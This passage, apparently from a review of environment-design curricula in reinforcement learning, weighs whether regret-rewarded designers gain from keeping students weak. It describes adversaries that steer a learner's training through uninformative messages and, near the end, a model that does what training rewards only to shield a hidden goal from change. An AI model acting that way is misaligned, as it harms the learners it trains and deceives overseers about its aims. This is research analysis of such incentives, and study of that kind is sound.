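- The staleness coefficient is 0.6, so the student often returns to levels that it hasn't practised recently.

The last feature helps most against forgetting. The others mostly prevent single updates or scores from dominating. Training a designer on the same score would remove the first protection, and the designer could then earn rewards from noise or T-mazes without teaching the student anything.

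### What PACE achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on 12 hand-made mazes and on Craftax, a large survival game with many floors, enemies and long-term goals. They ran each method with ten seeds. The interquartile mean in the table is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Method | Mazes, interquartile mean | Mazes, mean success rate | Craftax, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
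| Random levels | 0.657 | 0.599 | 27.7 |
| Prioritized level replay | 0.808 | 0.701 | 25.4 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 0.733 | 0.650 | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 0.739 | 0.650 | 22.7 |
| PACE | 0.964 | 0.828 | 31.2 |

PACE's lead in the mazes is large, but its 95% confidence interval (0.800 to 0.997) overlaps with that of prioritized level replay (0.607 to 0.950). Yuan and colleagues also chose the store size, replay probability and one other setting by performance on the same 12 mazes, so PACE's score on them is somewhat optimistic. The result on a 51 by 51 maze that was not among the 12 is better evidence. PACE's students solved it in 72.3% of trials, well ahead of the other methods.

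In Craftax, random levels beat all three of the older replay methods, so the scores those methods use to choose levels may have been doing harm. PACE had the highest reward, but the paper reports two different leads. The main text gives PACE an interquartile mean of 0.694, with the robust replay method second at 0.618, while the appendix gives it 0.750, with random levels second at 0.603. PACE's students also learned from new levels in this experiment, while students trained with the robust method and ACCEL did not, so the methods differed in more than their scores.

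Yuan and colleagues didn't compare PACE with Sampling for Learnability or marginal benefit, and they don't report which levels filled the store. Students trained on levels with large updates generalized well, but it is unclear how many of those updates came from progress and how many from noise or relearning.

### Credit for the effect on other levels

A level that improves one skill but harms another should earn less credit. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) add a term to ACCEL that accounts for these effects on other skills. They compare it to learning vocabulary, where studying Spanish helps an English learner more than studying Japanese does.

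TRACED estimates regret as positive value loss plus a second term, which measures how badly a learned model predicts the student's next observation. It then calculates the *co-learnability* of the levels trained in one round from the levels replayed in the next:

Co-learnability = average over the replayed levels of (previous estimated regret − new estimated regret)

Levels from the previous round gain credit if the student now does better on the replayed levels and lose credit if it does worse. A level's rank in the store depends on its estimated regret plus β times its co-learnability, where β is now a weight rather than a discount factor.

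Keeping the sign of each change makes this measure much harder to exploit. For each stored level, the recorded changes add up to its first estimate minus its last, so repeating a cycle can't produce endless credit. In the example with A and B, we can define regret as 1 minus the success rate. After its first round on A, the student plays B and its regret on A rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so A receives −0.6. From then on, TRACED measures each level just before the student relearns it, when its regret is 0.8, so the estimates stop changing and the credit is zero in every round.

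Zero credit doesn't stop the cycle, however, because both levels still have an estimated regret of 0.8, and this part of the score keeps them near the top of the store. Co-learnability would have to stay negative to push them out.

The measure is also very rough. The formula gives the same credit to every level trained in a round, so a harmful level can benefit from the useful ones beside it. Shapley values would separate the levels' effects by comparing many combinations of levels, but Cho and colleagues think they require too much computation. The previous estimate for a replayed level may be many rounds old, so the change can reflect everything the student has learned since. Because the store favours levels with high estimates, some of which are high by chance, the next estimate will tend to be lower even if the student has learned nothing.

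Over five seeds, students trained with TRACED for 10,000 updates solved 70% of trials on 12 test mazes. Removing co-learnability (β = 0) reduced this to 50%, and removing only the prediction term reduced it to 60%. When β was 100, co-learnability dominated the score and the success rate fell to 46%, possibly because the measure is useful as a correction but too noisy to rank levels by itself. On the walking robot, removing co-learnability lowered the mean return from 90 to 78, a difference within the uncertainty of the two figures.

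Cho and colleagues also ran TRACED and ACCEL for 45,000 updates with one seed each. After each student reached its best result, its success rate on the test mazes kept rising and falling. The researchers think the cause is instability in the student's policy, perhaps made worse by the way ACCEL edits levels. Students in these environments can lose a skill and recover it, and a designer rewarded for progress on the trained level could receive credit for each recovery.

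### Language models that write the levels

Success rates are easy to measure for programs and puzzles, so language-model designers often use them, though in different ways. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes Craftax levels as Python programs for a separate reinforcement-learning student. The language model's weights don't change in response to the student's results, so no reward can teach it to hold the student back. The results affect it only through its prompt and the choice of which earlier level it should modify.

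That choice follows a fixed rule. An earlier level is eligible if the student solves it at least half the time and succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every level already derived from it. The algorithm picks among eligible levels with probability proportional to their learnability. The language model then receives a description of the chosen level and the student's success rates, along with instructions for writing a new level. The rule focuses on gaps between what the student can and can't do. It never selects a fully mastered level, because the learnability of such a level is zero.

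This system, called DiCode, had a problem with the success rate itself. Craftax gives many small rewards for easy actions such as eating and collecting materials, and students pursued these instead of the level's goal. A low success rate could then mean either that the level was too hard or that the student was ignoring the goal, so the language model received misleading information about what to build next. DiCode now adds a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's expected return in the ordinary game. A trained designer would face the same ambiguity, and could be rewarded for it if a distracted student happened to succeed half the time.

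DiCode's students had a 17% higher mean return than those of the strongest competing method and won some late-game fights that the other methods' students never won. As the student improved, the language model also began removing helpful resources from levels to make them harder. This behavior came from the model's general abilities and the instructions in its prompt, though it resembles deliberate teaching. DiCode always devotes 20% of training to the ordinary game to keep the levels relevant.

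In SPADE, a system by Liu and colleagues, one model both writes environments as the designer and solves them as the student. Most of the designer's reward for a game depends on the student's average success rate over four training steps, so it partly reflects how quickly the student learns. This part of the reward is highest when the average is near 50%. The designer receives all of it if the student stays at 50% or rises through 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, but less if the student rises through 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, because the average is then 78%.

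The designer can therefore get the full reward from a game that teaches a lot, provided that the student starts badly enough, but it has no reason to prefer that game to one on which the student never improves. Unlike in PAIRED, training on a game affects the designer's reward for that same game, so the designer's update could teach it to avoid games that the student masters quickly. The regret term may weaken this effect, as may using one model for both roles, since the designer would be holding back a student that shares its weights.

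## Designers that are rewarded over the student's whole training

PAIRED's update hides the incentive to keep the student weak from the designer, but a change to the training procedure could reveal it. Krueger and colleagues studied how easily this happens with other learners. They built two small problems, which they call unit tests, where a learner can do better later by giving up some performance now. A learner passes if it doesn't make this trade.

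### A predictor that can make its own task easier

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is its squared error. It gets no information about them, and both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round instead of varying.

If a number has mean 0 and variance 1, predicting *c* gives an expected squared error of 1 + c². Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error per round, but it removes all the error on the first number. If the first number would otherwise also have variance 1, the total expected error falls from 2 to about 1.25 per round.

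Plain gradient descent passes this test. It moves each prediction towards the observed number, so the second prediction stays around zero. Like PAIRED's update, its gradient has no term for the next round.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which people normally use to tune a learner's settings. It trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learned weights, and then randomly adjusts every learner's settings. With large populations, the predictors often failed the test, although the loss function had not changed. A learner whose second prediction is above 0.5 has a lower loss in the next round, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it.

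### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

The second test is a repeated game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It cannot see that move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1, so an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is better for any discount factor above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so an agent that optimizes only its present reward should defect.

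An agent that cooperates in this game gives up reward now to get more later, like a designer that chooses level S or C in the earlier three-level example. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always passed the test. With population-based training, many failed by learning to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found more failures in larger populations and when agents were compared more often. A larger population is more likely to contain an agent with unusually good long-run results, and frequent comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

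### Why a short interval does not prevent this

The outer loop produced cooperation even when it compared the agents after every round. This is surprising because a defector always does better over one round than a cooperator in the same position.

Krueger and colleagues explain it with five agents that all cooperate and get 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it gets 0.5 in that round, and the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector gets −0.5 and is now the worst in the population. An agent gains from defecting only in the first round after it switches. Agents that keep defecting fall below the cooperators and are overwritten next.

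Krueger and colleagues therefore suspected that population-based training reveals long-run incentives in two ways. It can evaluate learners over a longer period than their own updates do, and it can exploit the fact that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too. They tested these explanations separately.

For the first, they used an outer loop that adjusts the agent by policy gradient to maximize its total reward over the last T rounds. The agent learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, so maximizing its reward over several rounds is enough by itself to produce cooperation.

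For the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. This agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs and learned to defect in the other 20. Some longer runs of 50,000 rounds also showed mostly cooperation. In the cooperative runs, the two averages stayed close together at about −0.07. Whenever defecting has the higher average, the agent switches to it and gets 0.5 once, but further defections give −0.5 and lower its average again.

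This failure depended on an artificial starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this, the Q-learning agent always learned to defect. A zero discount factor therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to defect, though this result doesn't show that such failures are common.

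The error also depends on the agent being unable to see its last move. If it could see that move, it could keep separate averages for the two situations, and defecting would be better by 0.5 in both. A short-sighted designer might likewise be less prone to this error if it could observe the student, because it could then compare levels for students of the same ability.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a safeguard called *context swapping*. It trains several learners in an equal number of copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates then improves the next round for the competitor that takes its place, so the outer loop no longer selects for cooperation.

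With context swapping, the results on both unit tests were again nearly the same as in training without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with a comparison after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs with context swapping passed.

It did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where a recommender predicts which of 10 kinds of article a user will click on. Seeing an article increases the user's interest in that kind of article, and users become more likely to return when the top article matches their interests. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders and, every 10 steps, replaced the less accurate ones with copies of the more accurate ones. The outer loop adjusted no settings, so any difference came from the copying.

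The copying made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made the user base and the users' interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, recommenders in the selected population caused less change than those trained without selection, so a learner may need to be fairly capable before selection can make use of the incentive.

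Context swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed under the outer loop, and without an outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become less alike, so a recommender that suits one set of users may do badly with the next.

The recommender is the closer model for environment design. Context swapping would move designers between students, so another designer would benefit when one designer weakened a student. But the students would become different as they trained, and a designer that had adapted to a student that can't turn right would be poorly prepared for one that can't turn left. Swapping would also remove a designer's incentive to prepare a student for later progress, since another designer would receive the benefit.

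In all these experiments, Krueger and colleagues deliberately gave the learner an easy way to influence its future. In the unit tests, the effect appears in the next round. A maze may affect a student's results only slightly and much later, so a designer would have much more trouble learning from the same kind of incentive.

### Steering through messages that carry no new information

A learned adversary can also handle much longer delays. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023), an adversary influences another program's training only by adding extra numbers to what that learner observes. These numbers depend only on the current situation, which the learner already observes in full, so they add no information. The adversary can't change the task or its rewards, and it has no access to the learner's actions or weights.

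The rule that produces the messages stays fixed within each training run. Lu and colleagues judge the rule by how the whole run turned out, adjust it, and start again with a new learner. The adversary is therefore rewarded for its effect on the learner's whole development, a kind of credit that PAIRED's update omits.

The experiments used simple control tasks and a small video game. An adversary rewarded for the learner's failures kept the learner's performance far below normal, while one rewarded for its successes helped it learn faster. In a third set of experiments, the adversary prepared the learner during training and could afterwards make it pursue a target other than the learner's own, nearly as well as an agent trained directly for that target. This worked even on learners the adversary had never encountered, because its messages shaped different learners in much the same way.

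The third result is an example of steering. The adversary's reward depends on what the learner does after training, so the adversary has to choose its early messages for their later effect. The result shows that an optimization process can find such effects even when it has very little influence. A level designer has more influence because it chooses which situations the student practises.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the messages can't affect a learner that stores a separate entry for every situation. The adversary exploits the way training a neural network in one situation changes its behaviour in others. A level designer, however, could harm even the simpler learner by leaving important situations out of its training.

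Lu and colleagues also tested an adversary that, like PAIRED's, trains continuously alongside the learner, updating on the latest results. They gave it more power than the adversary trained over whole runs, including the ability to change its messages during training and to train directly against the current learner. It still did less harm in the end, because the learner came to ignore it. They attribute this to the fact that it didn't account for the learner's long-term development. The two adversaries also used different optimization methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

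Because of the longer horizon, Lu and colleagues had to train about 8.4 million agents from scratch to balance a pole on a cart. This took only two hours on four GPUs because each agent was small and the simulation was very fast. The same procedure would take far more computation in the earlier maze experiments, where a single student could train for 250 million steps or more.

### Teachers that look ahead for the student's benefit

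A long horizon can also make a designer a better teacher, if its reward depends on the student doing well. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2018) treats the choice of tasks as a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. The teacher observes the student's weights and chooses the next task from a fixed list. Its reward is minus the time the student takes to learn that task. The run ends when the student reaches a required score on a target task, so the teacher's total reward is minus the total training time.

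This reward works only with a long horizon. A short-sighted teacher would choose whichever task the student could finish fastest, which might be one that it has already learned. A teacher that counts the time spent over the whole run has to choose tasks that bring the student closer to the target, because every wasted round adds time and lowers the teacher's total reward. If the reward is regret instead, a short-sighted teacher may help the student learn, but a far-sighted one has a reason not to.

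Narvekar and Stone tested this on a grid world with keys, locks and pits, and on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. For each new student, the teacher chose from 11 tasks in the grid world and 15 in the game, including the target task. Students trained by the learned teachers reached the required score faster than students trained on the target task alone. In the grid world, the learned teachers did about as well as an earlier method that needed extra information about the tasks, and in the game they beat another existing method.

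The teacher could also return to a task when the student needed more practice, so it could train the student for just five episodes at a time instead of waiting for the student to master each task. However, according to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), learning a separate teaching policy for each student and task takes a great deal of computation.

Li and colleagues developed SHED, a version that uses fewer resources and whose designer sees the student's scores on a set of test levels. An earlier form of the method appeared in *Enhancing the Hierarchical Environment Design via Generative Trajectory Modeling* (2023). The designer builds 50 levels for one student and tries to maximize the student's total progress over all of them. It then starts again with an untrained student, building 2,500 levels over 50 students.

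To get more out of this experience, Li and colleagues also train a model of the student's learning. The model takes the student's current test scores and a level, and generates scores the student might have after training on that level. The designer then learns from a mixture of real and generated examples.

In a rocket-landing task, a two-legged walking task and mazes, SHED's students did better on unfamiliar levels than students trained with PAIRED, ACCEL or random levels. Without the generated examples, the designer only matched ACCEL in two of the three tasks. The limit of 50 levels per student favours a designer that has already practised on other students, so the results are weak evidence of how PAIRED would do in a normal run. The main comparison also does not include a version of SHED that looks only one level ahead, so it does not measure how much the long horizon contributed.

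### Language-model teachers

In the previous two systems, the teacher chooses from a short list or sets a few parameters. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the training problems. The teacher and student start as copies of the same model. The researchers collect a set of hard maths problems, each of which this model failed to solve in 128 attempts. The teacher never sees these problems. It writes questions with answers, the student trains on them for a few steps, and the teacher's reward is the change in the student's results on a sample of the hard problems.

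Training on the best questions from this process together with the hard problems worked better than training on the hard problems alone. On one set of problems, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose by 9.3 percentage points, about twice what training on the hard problems alone achieved. On another it rose by 4.2 points. Only about a third of the teacher's best questions had correct answers, but most were well posed, and Sundaram and colleagues concluded that being well posed mattered more than having a correct answer. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself.

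Other teachers were trained on learnability, which rewards questions that the student answers correctly about half the time. These teachers lost about 70% of the original model's diversity, and some made their students' performance collapse. The teachers rewarded for measured improvement kept their diversity and gave more consistent results.

This teacher is rewarded for how training changes the student, so it has an incentive to steer the student in a direction that people chose. The reward covers only one step of training, because after each test, training on the next set of questions starts from the same baseline student. A trained student becomes the new baseline only when the teacher's average reward stays above a threshold.

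A teacher that maximized its reward over the whole run might prefer to keep the student's improvements just below this threshold. If the threshold is 5 points, a teacher that keeps producing improvements of 4 points could collect that reward indefinitely, because the student keeps returning to the same starting point. A teacher that produces improvements of 6 points soon faces a stronger student and has to find a further improvement. The actual teacher is rewarded only for the questions it has just written, so its reward does not reflect this incentive.

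A similar limit applies to the tutoring models in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026). They are rewarded for how much a simulated student learns during a conversation, but the student is a language model whose weights never change. The tutor can learn to affect the student within one conversation but can't gain from making it weaker in the next. The paper also found that whether this reward favours teaching over giving the answer depends on how learning is measured.

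### What would lengthen a regret designer's horizon

SHED has nearly everything a designer would need to act on the long-run incentive in regret. It observes the student's abilities, models how levels change them and learns from its total reward over 50 levels. If it were rewarded for regret instead of progress, it would search for ways to keep the student weak. In the three-level example, its total reward over 50 rounds would be 5.8 if it started with T, 40.0 with S and 49.2 with C.

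Fifty students were enough for SHED's designer to learn useful teaching in these tasks. But the designer sets only a few parameters, such as gravity and wind in the rocket-landing task. Li and colleagues expect the method to become less efficient when the designer has many more choices, as in PAIRED, where the designer places every wall.

A smaller change would be to run several regret designers in parallel, each with its own student, and copy the ones with the highest reward. Each designer's own update could remain short-sighted. The outcome would depend on when the outer loop compares the designers and what it measures, as the three-level example shows:

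| First level | Regret in round 1 | Total regret over three rounds | Regret in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| S | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

An outer loop that compared designers by their total reward over three rounds would copy the one that chose S, but a loop that compared only their last-round rewards, as Krueger and colleagues did in their unit tests, would copy the one that chose C. Using only the last round ignores the reward that this designer gave up at the start, so it can favour steering even when later gains have not yet made up for that loss.

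The outcome also depends on what the outer loop copies. If it copies only the designer, the copy has to succeed with another student, so selection favours designers that weaken students in general. If it also copies the student, it directly spreads weak students through the population. Regret would then rise even if no designer had learned anything, and observers could easily mistake this selection effect for sabotage.

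Dennis and colleagues trained populations of designers, but only with the minimax reward. For each episode, they drew one designer and one student at random from their populations. This mixing resembles context swapping, because a designer that weakened a student would share the benefit with all the other designers. A minimax designer also has little to gain from a weak student. The experiment therefore doesn't show how selection would affect regret designers that each have their own student.

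Sharing value estimates across levels could lengthen the designer's horizon without a population. PAIRED's critic takes only the unfinished maze as input, so sharing its estimates would help little. If the critic also received the student's test scores, its prediction would rise when a maze left the student weaker, and the designer would get credit for that rise almost immediately instead of having to wait for the regret on later mazes.

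A designer that sees the student's scores but is rewarded for only one level at a time can find the student's existing weaknesses faster, but it still has no incentive to create new ones. If the designer also had a long-run reward, memory of the student would make steering easier, because the designer could tell when a habit had formed and then switch to levels that exploit it.

Researchers who tune a method also form an outer loop. For the maze-complexity experiment, Dennis and colleagues chose PAIRED's settings by the length of the routes that students solved, so their tuning favoured teaching.

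Such a search is much weaker than population-based training. It chooses among a limited number of settings, usually once, after the runs have finished. Population-based training copies the learned weights, and does so many times within a run. Krueger and colleagues cite both differences to explain why population-based training has unusual control over what a learner becomes. An automated system that continually selected designers by regret would need more scrutiny than an ordinary search over learning rates. Selecting designers by the student's results on separate test levels would reverse the incentive.

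### Goals that reach beyond the rewarded level

All these changes alter what the designer gets credit for. More speculatively, a designer trained only on present regret might come to value later regret as well. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training can produce a model that pursues its own objective, which may differ from the one training rewarded.

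This is worth taking seriously because training often can't separate a designer that aims for high regret on the current maze from one that aims for high regret in general. Both will build the same maze whenever the best choice now is also the best for later, so training would reinforce both objectives equally. Lu and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 that found something similar in ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which after training pursued goals that had only correlated with their reward. Those goals concerned what to do within a task, however, so the studies are not evidence of a preference for reward in later episodes.

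The main argument against it is that the two objectives don't always lead to the same choice. A designer that chose S over T to increase regret in later rounds would give up 0.1 of regret now, and PAIRED's update would make that choice less likely each time. For C, the loss would be 0.7. A preference for later regret could survive only where it gives up little or no current regret, such as when two levels have equal regret or the loss is too small to distinguish from the noise in PAIRED's estimate.

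Even if PAIRED's designer somehow acquired a preference for later regret, it would have had no opportunity to learn which mazes produce it, because neither its observations nor its reward for a maze depends on how that maze changes the student. For designers of this size, a learned long-run goal is therefore a very unlikely explanation of a weak student.

The argument from ignorance is weaker for a language model. It may already know from its original training that students forget, that practice forms habits and that a stronger student makes a teacher's task harder, so it would not have to discover these effects through its reward as a designer. The other objection still applies, since training would penalize any choice that gave up present reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way around this, in which a model does what training rewards only to keep training from changing its real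 goal. Such a model would need to understand that it is being trained and to care about what happens after its next update. Sundaram and colleagues did not test whether their teacher had such preferences. Its success at improving the student doesn't show whether it did, because a teacher with a longer-term goal could have earned its reward in the same way.

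## What a curriculum record can and cannot show about incentives

Papers on environment design usually report how the levels changed during training, how the agents scored on them, and how the student later did on test levels. These measurements don't show why a designer chose one level over another. A reader can still use them to rule out some explanations, but only if they know what each measurement leaves out.

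### What the usual curves measure

| Curve | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wall count | How full the mazes are | Whether the walls lengthen the route |
| Shortest path | How far a perfect player would travel | Whether the student can find the route |
| Solved path | The shortest path on levels the student solved | Whether the levels changed or the student did |
| Track curvature | How sharply a race track bends | Whether the student can drive it |
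| Training return | Scores on the designer's own levels | Whether high scores come from skill or easy levels |
| Estimated regret | The number a method ranks or rewards levels by | The true gap to the best possible score |
| Designer's entropy | How evenly the designer spreads each choice | How much the finished levels differ |

Which of two designers built the harder mazes can depend on the measure of complexity. When Jiang and colleagues combined PAIRED's designer with replay, its mazes had more walls than plain PAIRED's but shorter routes.

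Shortest path length is also hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues count an impossible maze as having length zero. If 30% of random mazes are impossible and the rest have routes averaging 10 steps, the overall average is 7. A method that only stopped using impossible mazes would raise the average to 10 without making any route longer.

The length of solved paths depends on the student as well as the levels. A student that trains on random mazes will solve longer ones as it learns, even if the generator never changes. Jiang and colleagues also tracked how hard it was to compress the student's sequence of actions. This measure fell under every method because the students stopped making aimless moves, so a fall doesn't mean that the levels became easier.

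Complexity curves also depend on how the players learn. Dennis and colleagues kept the designer's reward the same but trained the players on the ordinary maze reward, and got more complex mazes. A difference between two complexity curves therefore need not reflect a difference in the designer's incentive.

Estimated regret may be the most misleading curve, since its name suggests the quantity of interest. A low value can mean that a level is mastered or impossible, and under the usual scores it can also mean that a solvable level is still too hard. Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between positive value loss and true regret. The bound grows with a prediction error, which their method, TRACED, adds to positive value loss with weight α. This changes the error's coefficient in the bound from L to |L − α|, where L depends on the task. The correction tightens the bound when α is close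 to L and loosens it when α is more than 2L. The bound also includes a constant that the correction doesn't affect.

The entropy of a designer's policy is also an unreliable measure of how varied its mazes are. PAIRED's designer receives a new vector of random numbers for each maze, so it could choose every action with certainty, which means zero entropy, and still build a different maze each time. A designer that places walls at random has high entropy, but its mazes may all pose much the same problem.

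### Robust prioritized level replay

Robust prioritized level replay gives the cleanest evidence that choosing levels by estimated regret makes them harder. Jiang and colleagues ran each method ten times on mazes with up to 25 wall blocks. Random mazes kept the same average wall count and path length throughout training. The mazes that replay selected had more walls and longer paths, and the paths kept getting longer as training continued. The method's generator never changes and nothing edits the levels, so the increase must come from selection. Dropping impossible mazes could explain an early jump in path length, but probably not a steady rise.

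It is less clear that the selection favoured high regret. In the robot-navigation task of *No Regrets*, the usual scores followed the student's success rate. A rule that favoured mazes the student can usually solve would also pick longer mazes as the student learned to solve them. Complexity can therefore rise with the student's skill even if the selected levels do not improve that skill.

The table gives average results on levels the students had not trained on. The first two columns come from Jiang and colleagues and the last two from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles.

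| Training method | Mazes, 25-block training (return) | Formula One tracks (return) | Mazes, 0–60-block training (success rate) | BipedalWalker (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 | not listed | 0.05 | −6 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 | 0.39 | −3 |
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 | 0.62 | 61 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 0.6 | 534 | 0.71 | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | not listed | not listed | 0.88 | 141 |
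| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | not listed | not listed | 0.90 | 203 |

The order is the same in every column, and PAIRED does worse than random levels each time. Its students had some success on BipedalWalker's flat terrain, where they averaged a return of 207, against 262 for students trained on random levels, but they failed on the obstacles.

The size of these gaps depends on the set-up. When Jiang and colleagues raised the limit from 25 to 50 blocks, students trained on random mazes or with replay solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. Students trained with PAIRED still did worse than those trained on random mazes. According to Jiang and colleagues, PAIRED's designer could place 50 blocks in the original 2020 comparison, while the random mazes were limited to 25, so some of PAIRED's early advantage may have come from the extra walls.

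The maze comparison between ACCEL and PAIRED is also less controlled than the table suggests, because the ACCEL paper took its PAIRED maze results from Jiang and colleagues' runs. The BipedalWalker column is the better test because its PAIRED results come from the ACCEL paper's own training runs. Mediratta and colleagues later ran both methods on the same 12 test mazes and got 0.61 for ACCEL and 0.21 for PAIRED, both well below the earlier figures.

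Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the drop may have occurred because the ACCEL evaluation ran episodes in parallel, which favours short episodes. In an extreme case, if 100 episodes start together and counting stops after the first 50 finish, the count includes the quick successes and leaves out the failures, which run to the time limit. Chance also matters, since another comparison in the same paper, with ten seeds instead of five, gave ACCEL 0.75. ACCEL still leads PAIRED despite these issues, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

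### ACCEL and its editor

ACCEL's mazes gained walls faster than those of any other method and had longer routes. In BipedalWalker, a growing share of its stored levels were extremely challenging, which its developers defined as passing set thresholds for stump height, gap width and ground roughness. The paper's caption reads, "The complexity emerges purely in pursuit of high-regret levels."

The word "purely" is stronger than the experiments support, because ACCEL starts with empty rooms, where the wall count can only go up. Suppose each edit picks one of the 169 cells at random, adding a wall if the cell is empty and removing it if not. After ten rounds of five edits, a maze would have about 38 walls on average, even with no ranking. If adding and removing were equally likely, and removing did nothing in an empty room, the average would still be about five. BipedalWalker's edits raise or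 lower an obstacle setting by a fixed step from a low starting point, so the settings should drift upwards too.

Drift alone probably can't explain ACCEL's results. Random flips would eventually block about half the cells, and most such mazes have no route to the goal. The ranking is the obvious candidate for what keeps the mazes solvable. A direct test would be to keep the edits but choose levels regardless of score, while recording complexity and transfer. The published ablations instead change the editor and keep the ranking. After 10,000 updates, students trained with the random editor solved 79% of the test mazes, those trained with a learned editor 74%, and those trained with no editor 58%.

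Another analysis shows that the later levels were harder for the student. ACCEL's developers saved copies of the student after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates and tested all four on successive generations of one maze. Every copy could solve generation 27, but only the two latest did well on generation 63. They repeated the test on 20 mazes from the final store and their ancestors. The earliest copy reliably solved only mazes with few walls and short paths, while the latest solved almost all of them. In these mazes, wall count and path length were therefore good indicators of difficulty for the student.

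In BipedalWalker, the levels became much harder than the student could reliably solve. After 50,000 updates, ACCEL's students solved 12% of freshly generated extremely challenging levels, compared with 1% for students trained with prioritized level replay. A store full of such levels indicates what the scoring rule kept, but is only weak evidence of what the student had learned.

### Why ranking worked better than training a designer

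In Jiang and colleagues' runs, the trained designer, PAIRED, produced increasingly complex mazes, as the ranking rules did. Its mazes eventually matched the complexity that replay had reached in a fraction of the updates. With the same 25-block budget and inherited settings, Mediratta and colleagues got sparse mazes. Yet the students did about equally badly in the two sets of runs, with a mean return of 0.2 in one and a success rate of 0.24 in the other, so even the direction of PAIRED's complexity curve is a poor guide to how well its students will do.

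The main advantage of a ranking rule is that it only has to identify good levels, while a trained designer has to learn to produce them. Suppose that one random maze in 200 is useful to the current student. A batch of a thousand will include at least one useful maze more than 99% of the time, and the rule can replay it at once. PAIRED's designer has to generate such mazes by chance often enough for many small updates to make them likely. When the student changes, the rule can switch to another stored maze in the next episode, but the designer needs more training to change what it produces.

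Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search works when regret depends on only a few features of a level, however many settings the level has, because the search covers those features without placing every wall correctly.

The replay loop also seems to work when the editor has had some training. The learned editor's 74% is within the uncertainty of the random editor's 79%, and the settings listed for ACCEL's small lava-grid experiment use an editor trained to raise positive value loss. That experiment still produced levels with more and more lava, and the student scored almost perfectly on them. An editor makes only a few changes before it gets its reward, and the ranking discards its failed levels. PAIRED has no such filter, since both players train on whatever the designer builds.

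Exploration explains much of the rest. In the 60-block mazes, adding an entropy bonus helped PAIRED slightly more than replacing its trained designer with random edits. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that the bonus mattered more than the choice between training and random search. One method can beat another for any of these reasons even if the designer gains nothing from a weak student.

### Five explanations for a student that stays weak

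Several processes can leave a student weak while the designer or buffer keeps selecting high-scoring levels. Each implies at least one prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| The designer pursues a long-run incentive | It repeatedly passes over levels that would pay more now, and its later reward rises by more than it gave up |
| The designer exploits the present gap | Its levels are close to the highest-paying ones for the current players, and it abandons them once the gap closes |
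| The designer's exploration has collapsed | Other levels would pay more now, and passing them over brings no later gain on average |
| The buffer selects levels that do not teach | These levels fill a larger share of the store than of the generator's output, and emptying the store restores the balance for a while |
| The student fails to explore | It stays weak on random levels too, but learns from the same levels if it tries a wider range of actions |

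More than one explanation can hold in the same run. In CarRacing, for example, PAIRED's designer could exploit the gap for so long only because the student wasn't learning from its failures. The buffer explanation has the most direct support. Beukman and colleagues showed that selection by exact regret can fill a buffer with levels whose regret cannot fall, and *No Regrets* found buffers full of levels the student had already mastered.

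The clearest sign that a designer is pursuing a long-run incentive would be that it gives up regret now and gets more later. A reward curve that dips and then climbs isn't enough to show this. Jiang and colleagues saw mild cycles of this kind in mazes, where the reward of PAIRED's designer fell as the student adapted to its levels, then rose when the designer found new ones that favoured the antagonist. The designer may have been taking the best reward it could find all along. Showing that it gave up reward would require knowing how much other levels would have given at the time, which training curves don't include.

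### Tests that would separate the explanations

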